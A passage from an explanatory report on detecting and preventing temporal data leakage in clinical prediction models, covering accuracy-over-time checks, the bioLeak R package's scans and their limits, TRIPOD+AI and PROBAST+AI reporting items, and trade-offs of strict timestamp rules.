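Several inputs can carry the same leak, so researchers should also remove inputs in groups, preferably based on who writes them and when. For example, removing everything that coders write tests that whole source at once, even if some entries are about infection and others about palliative care. Any resulting drop in performance may not come entirely from the leak, because coders' entries also include facts that doctors knew on the first day.

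### Checking accuracy over time

Researchers can also plot a model's accuracy against the time remaining before the event. A model that relies on staff's reactions would often improve sharply in the last few hours, when the orders begin. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* describes a model for catheter-related blood clots in children whose AUROC stayed about the same from 24 to 72 hours before staff recognised the clot. This is some evidence that the model did not depend on orders placed shortly before the clot was recognised.

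But a lasting clue would also produce a flat curve. The curve would look the same whether the clue was legitimate, such as age (the children with clots tended to be older), or came from how the researchers chose time points for children without clots. Another model in the review, which predicted death in children with respiratory disease, had no defined time zero or prediction window, so nobody could plot such a curve for it.

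Scoring only the predictions made before clinicians act, as Kamran and colleagues did for sepsis, tests more directly whether a model depends on clinicians' orders. This test can miss cases where clinicians already suspected the condition but hadn't recorded it, and it adds little if the first order also sets time zero. A silent trial, which runs the model on live data without showing clinicians its predictions, can reveal inputs that arrive too late to use, but it doesn't correct contaminated labels.

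### What leakage software can find

Software can automate some of these checks. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, describes an R package that keeps each patient's rows together, looks for near-identical samples in the training and test data, and scans for inputs that predict the outcome too well. The package is best suited to finding faults in how researchers split and prepare data.

The scan of single inputs converts each AUROC to a score of 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By default, it flags scores of 0.9 or more. For an input that is either present or absent, the score is the difference between its frequency in positive and negative cases. In the palliative-care example, 60% of the patients who died and 1% of the survivors had the code, so the score is 0.59. The scan would not flag the code, although most of those codes were added after the first day.

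Korkmaz found the same weakness when testing a model that predicted survival at three years from gene activity in 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies. Korkmaz added three leaky inputs, including the outcome itself blurred with random noise, and the AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.810. The blurred outcome scored only 0.54, so the scan missed it. A second scan, which considers all inputs together, distinguished the leaky version (p = 0.01) from a clean one (p = 0.27). However, this second scan also flagged clean data in simulations with a real link between inputs and outcome.

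Another of the package's tests shuffles the outcomes among patients to see whether the model's predictions match the true outcomes better than chance. In simulations where some inputs really did predict the outcome, Korkmaz moved a later measurement into an earlier row, as a faulty time filter might:

| Number of patients | Positive result, clean data | Positive result, later measurement included |
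|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% | 65% |
| 250 | 82% | 95% |
| 500 | 98% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

With 1,000 patients, the test gives a positive result every time, whether or not there is a leak. It detects that the model predicts something, but not whether the model should have had the information. Korkmaz acknowledges that the package can't prove a dataset has no leaks.

### Whether statistics alone can detect a leak

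These results fit Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues' argument that no statistical method can identify leakage. The argument is correct for a table of values without times or documentation. Suppose that coders at one hospital add the palliative-care code after discharge, while family doctors send another hospital a list of palliative patients before they arrive. The two hospitals could produce identical tables. The code is a leak in the first table and a legitimate input in the second, but any method that uses only the values must give the same answer for both.

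If storage times are reliable, a program can compare each one with the prediction time and reject any data stored later, without a statistical test. Statistics are still useful for deciding what to check first, such as the identification numbers that predicted breast cancer in the 2008 contest.

### What the guidelines ask about timing and blinding

Two sets of guidelines cover these points for medical prediction models. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons et al., 2024) sets out what researchers should report. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen et al., 2025) updates the older PROBAST checklist for judging a study's quality and risk of bias.

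One question in PROBAST+AI is whether the inputs were "available at the time the model was intended to be used". The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) similarly requires a description of how and when researchers measured each input, and notes that the measurement should happen "before or at the time the model is intended to be used". Researchers should also name the intended users, the decision the model will inform, and the point in the patient's care at which it will run, because readers need these details to judge whether an input came too late.

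PROBAST+AI includes a question on blinding, "Were outcome assessments made without use or knowledge of predictor data?" The corresponding TRIPOD+AI item is "Report any actions to blind assessment of the outcome to be predicted". Like the older checklist, neither specifically covers whether the labeller knew what happened to the patient later. But TRIPOD+AI's expanded checklist includes advice to describe, where appropriate, what information the labellers had, and a full description would show whether they knew about a death.

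Blinding labellers to the inputs can conflict with the two-stage review. A reviewer who judges what staff could have known at 08:00 has to read the entries from before 08:00, many of which are also inputs, so a strict answer to the PROBAST+AI question on blinding would be "no". Moons and colleagues do not treat one such answer as automatically proving a high risk of bias, so researchers can explain why they needed that label. They should not use it as the only test of accuracy, though, because a model could match the label by copying the reviewers' reasoning.

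"Leakage" can also mislead readers of these guidelines. The PROBAST+AI glossary uses "data leakage" to mean that data from a model's development get into its evaluation. A study could therefore correctly report no data leakage in this sense even if it used billing codes recorded after discharge. The separate question about availability covers those codes.

Reporting guidelines help only if researchers follow them, and in the review of ten models built on the children's intensive-care database, only one study reported following any version of TRIPOD.

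Neither guideline is a legal requirement. Moons and colleagues suggest that regulators' clinical reviewers could use PROBAST+AI to assess software submitted as a medical device, and they describe the use of prediction models in healthcare as "largely unregulated and non-standardised". Official US rules govern how coders assign ICD codes, and so affect any label taken from those codes. But a label that meets these rules may still be a poor record of when a disease began or when doctors recognised it.

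### When strict rules remove too much

A strict time rule can also discard information that a model in live use would have. Ramadan and colleagues point out that doctors recognise some conditions, such as broken limbs and burns, soon after a patient arrives. A researcher who excludes MIMIC's undated codes loses these early diagnoses along with the late ones. At a hospital with a timestamped problem list, the researcher could recover many of the early ones. Codes from earlier stays can supply long-term conditions such as diabetes, but not new injuries such as a broken leg.

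Albu and colleagues describe a similar choice for drug orders that have a date but no time. The cautious option is to assign them the end of the day. If doctors place nearly all their orders before noon, a less cautious researcher could assign them 12:00.

Suppose a model runs at 18:00, and doctors placed 950 of 1,000 orders before noon and the other 50 after 18:00. The cautious rule withholds all 1,000 orders, including the 950 that would be available to the live model. The noon rule includes all 1,000, so 50 of them are leaks. These are only 5% of the orders, but they may be mostly for patients who suddenly got worse in the evening, the patients the model is supposed to find.

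Training the model under both rules would show whether the choice matters. If the scores are nearly the same, the team can use the cautious rule and lose little. If the noon rule does much better, the team needs to find out when doctors placed the orders, perhaps by recording the true times on the live system for a few weeks.

The team may still need to decide how to use an entry whose storage time is reliable. If a night doctor orders a blood culture for the appendicitis patient at 07:30 on Wednesday, the 08:00 model may use the order. The doctor already knows about it, but the nurse in charge may not. The team can keep the order as an input and report the model's accuracy separately for patients with and without such an order.
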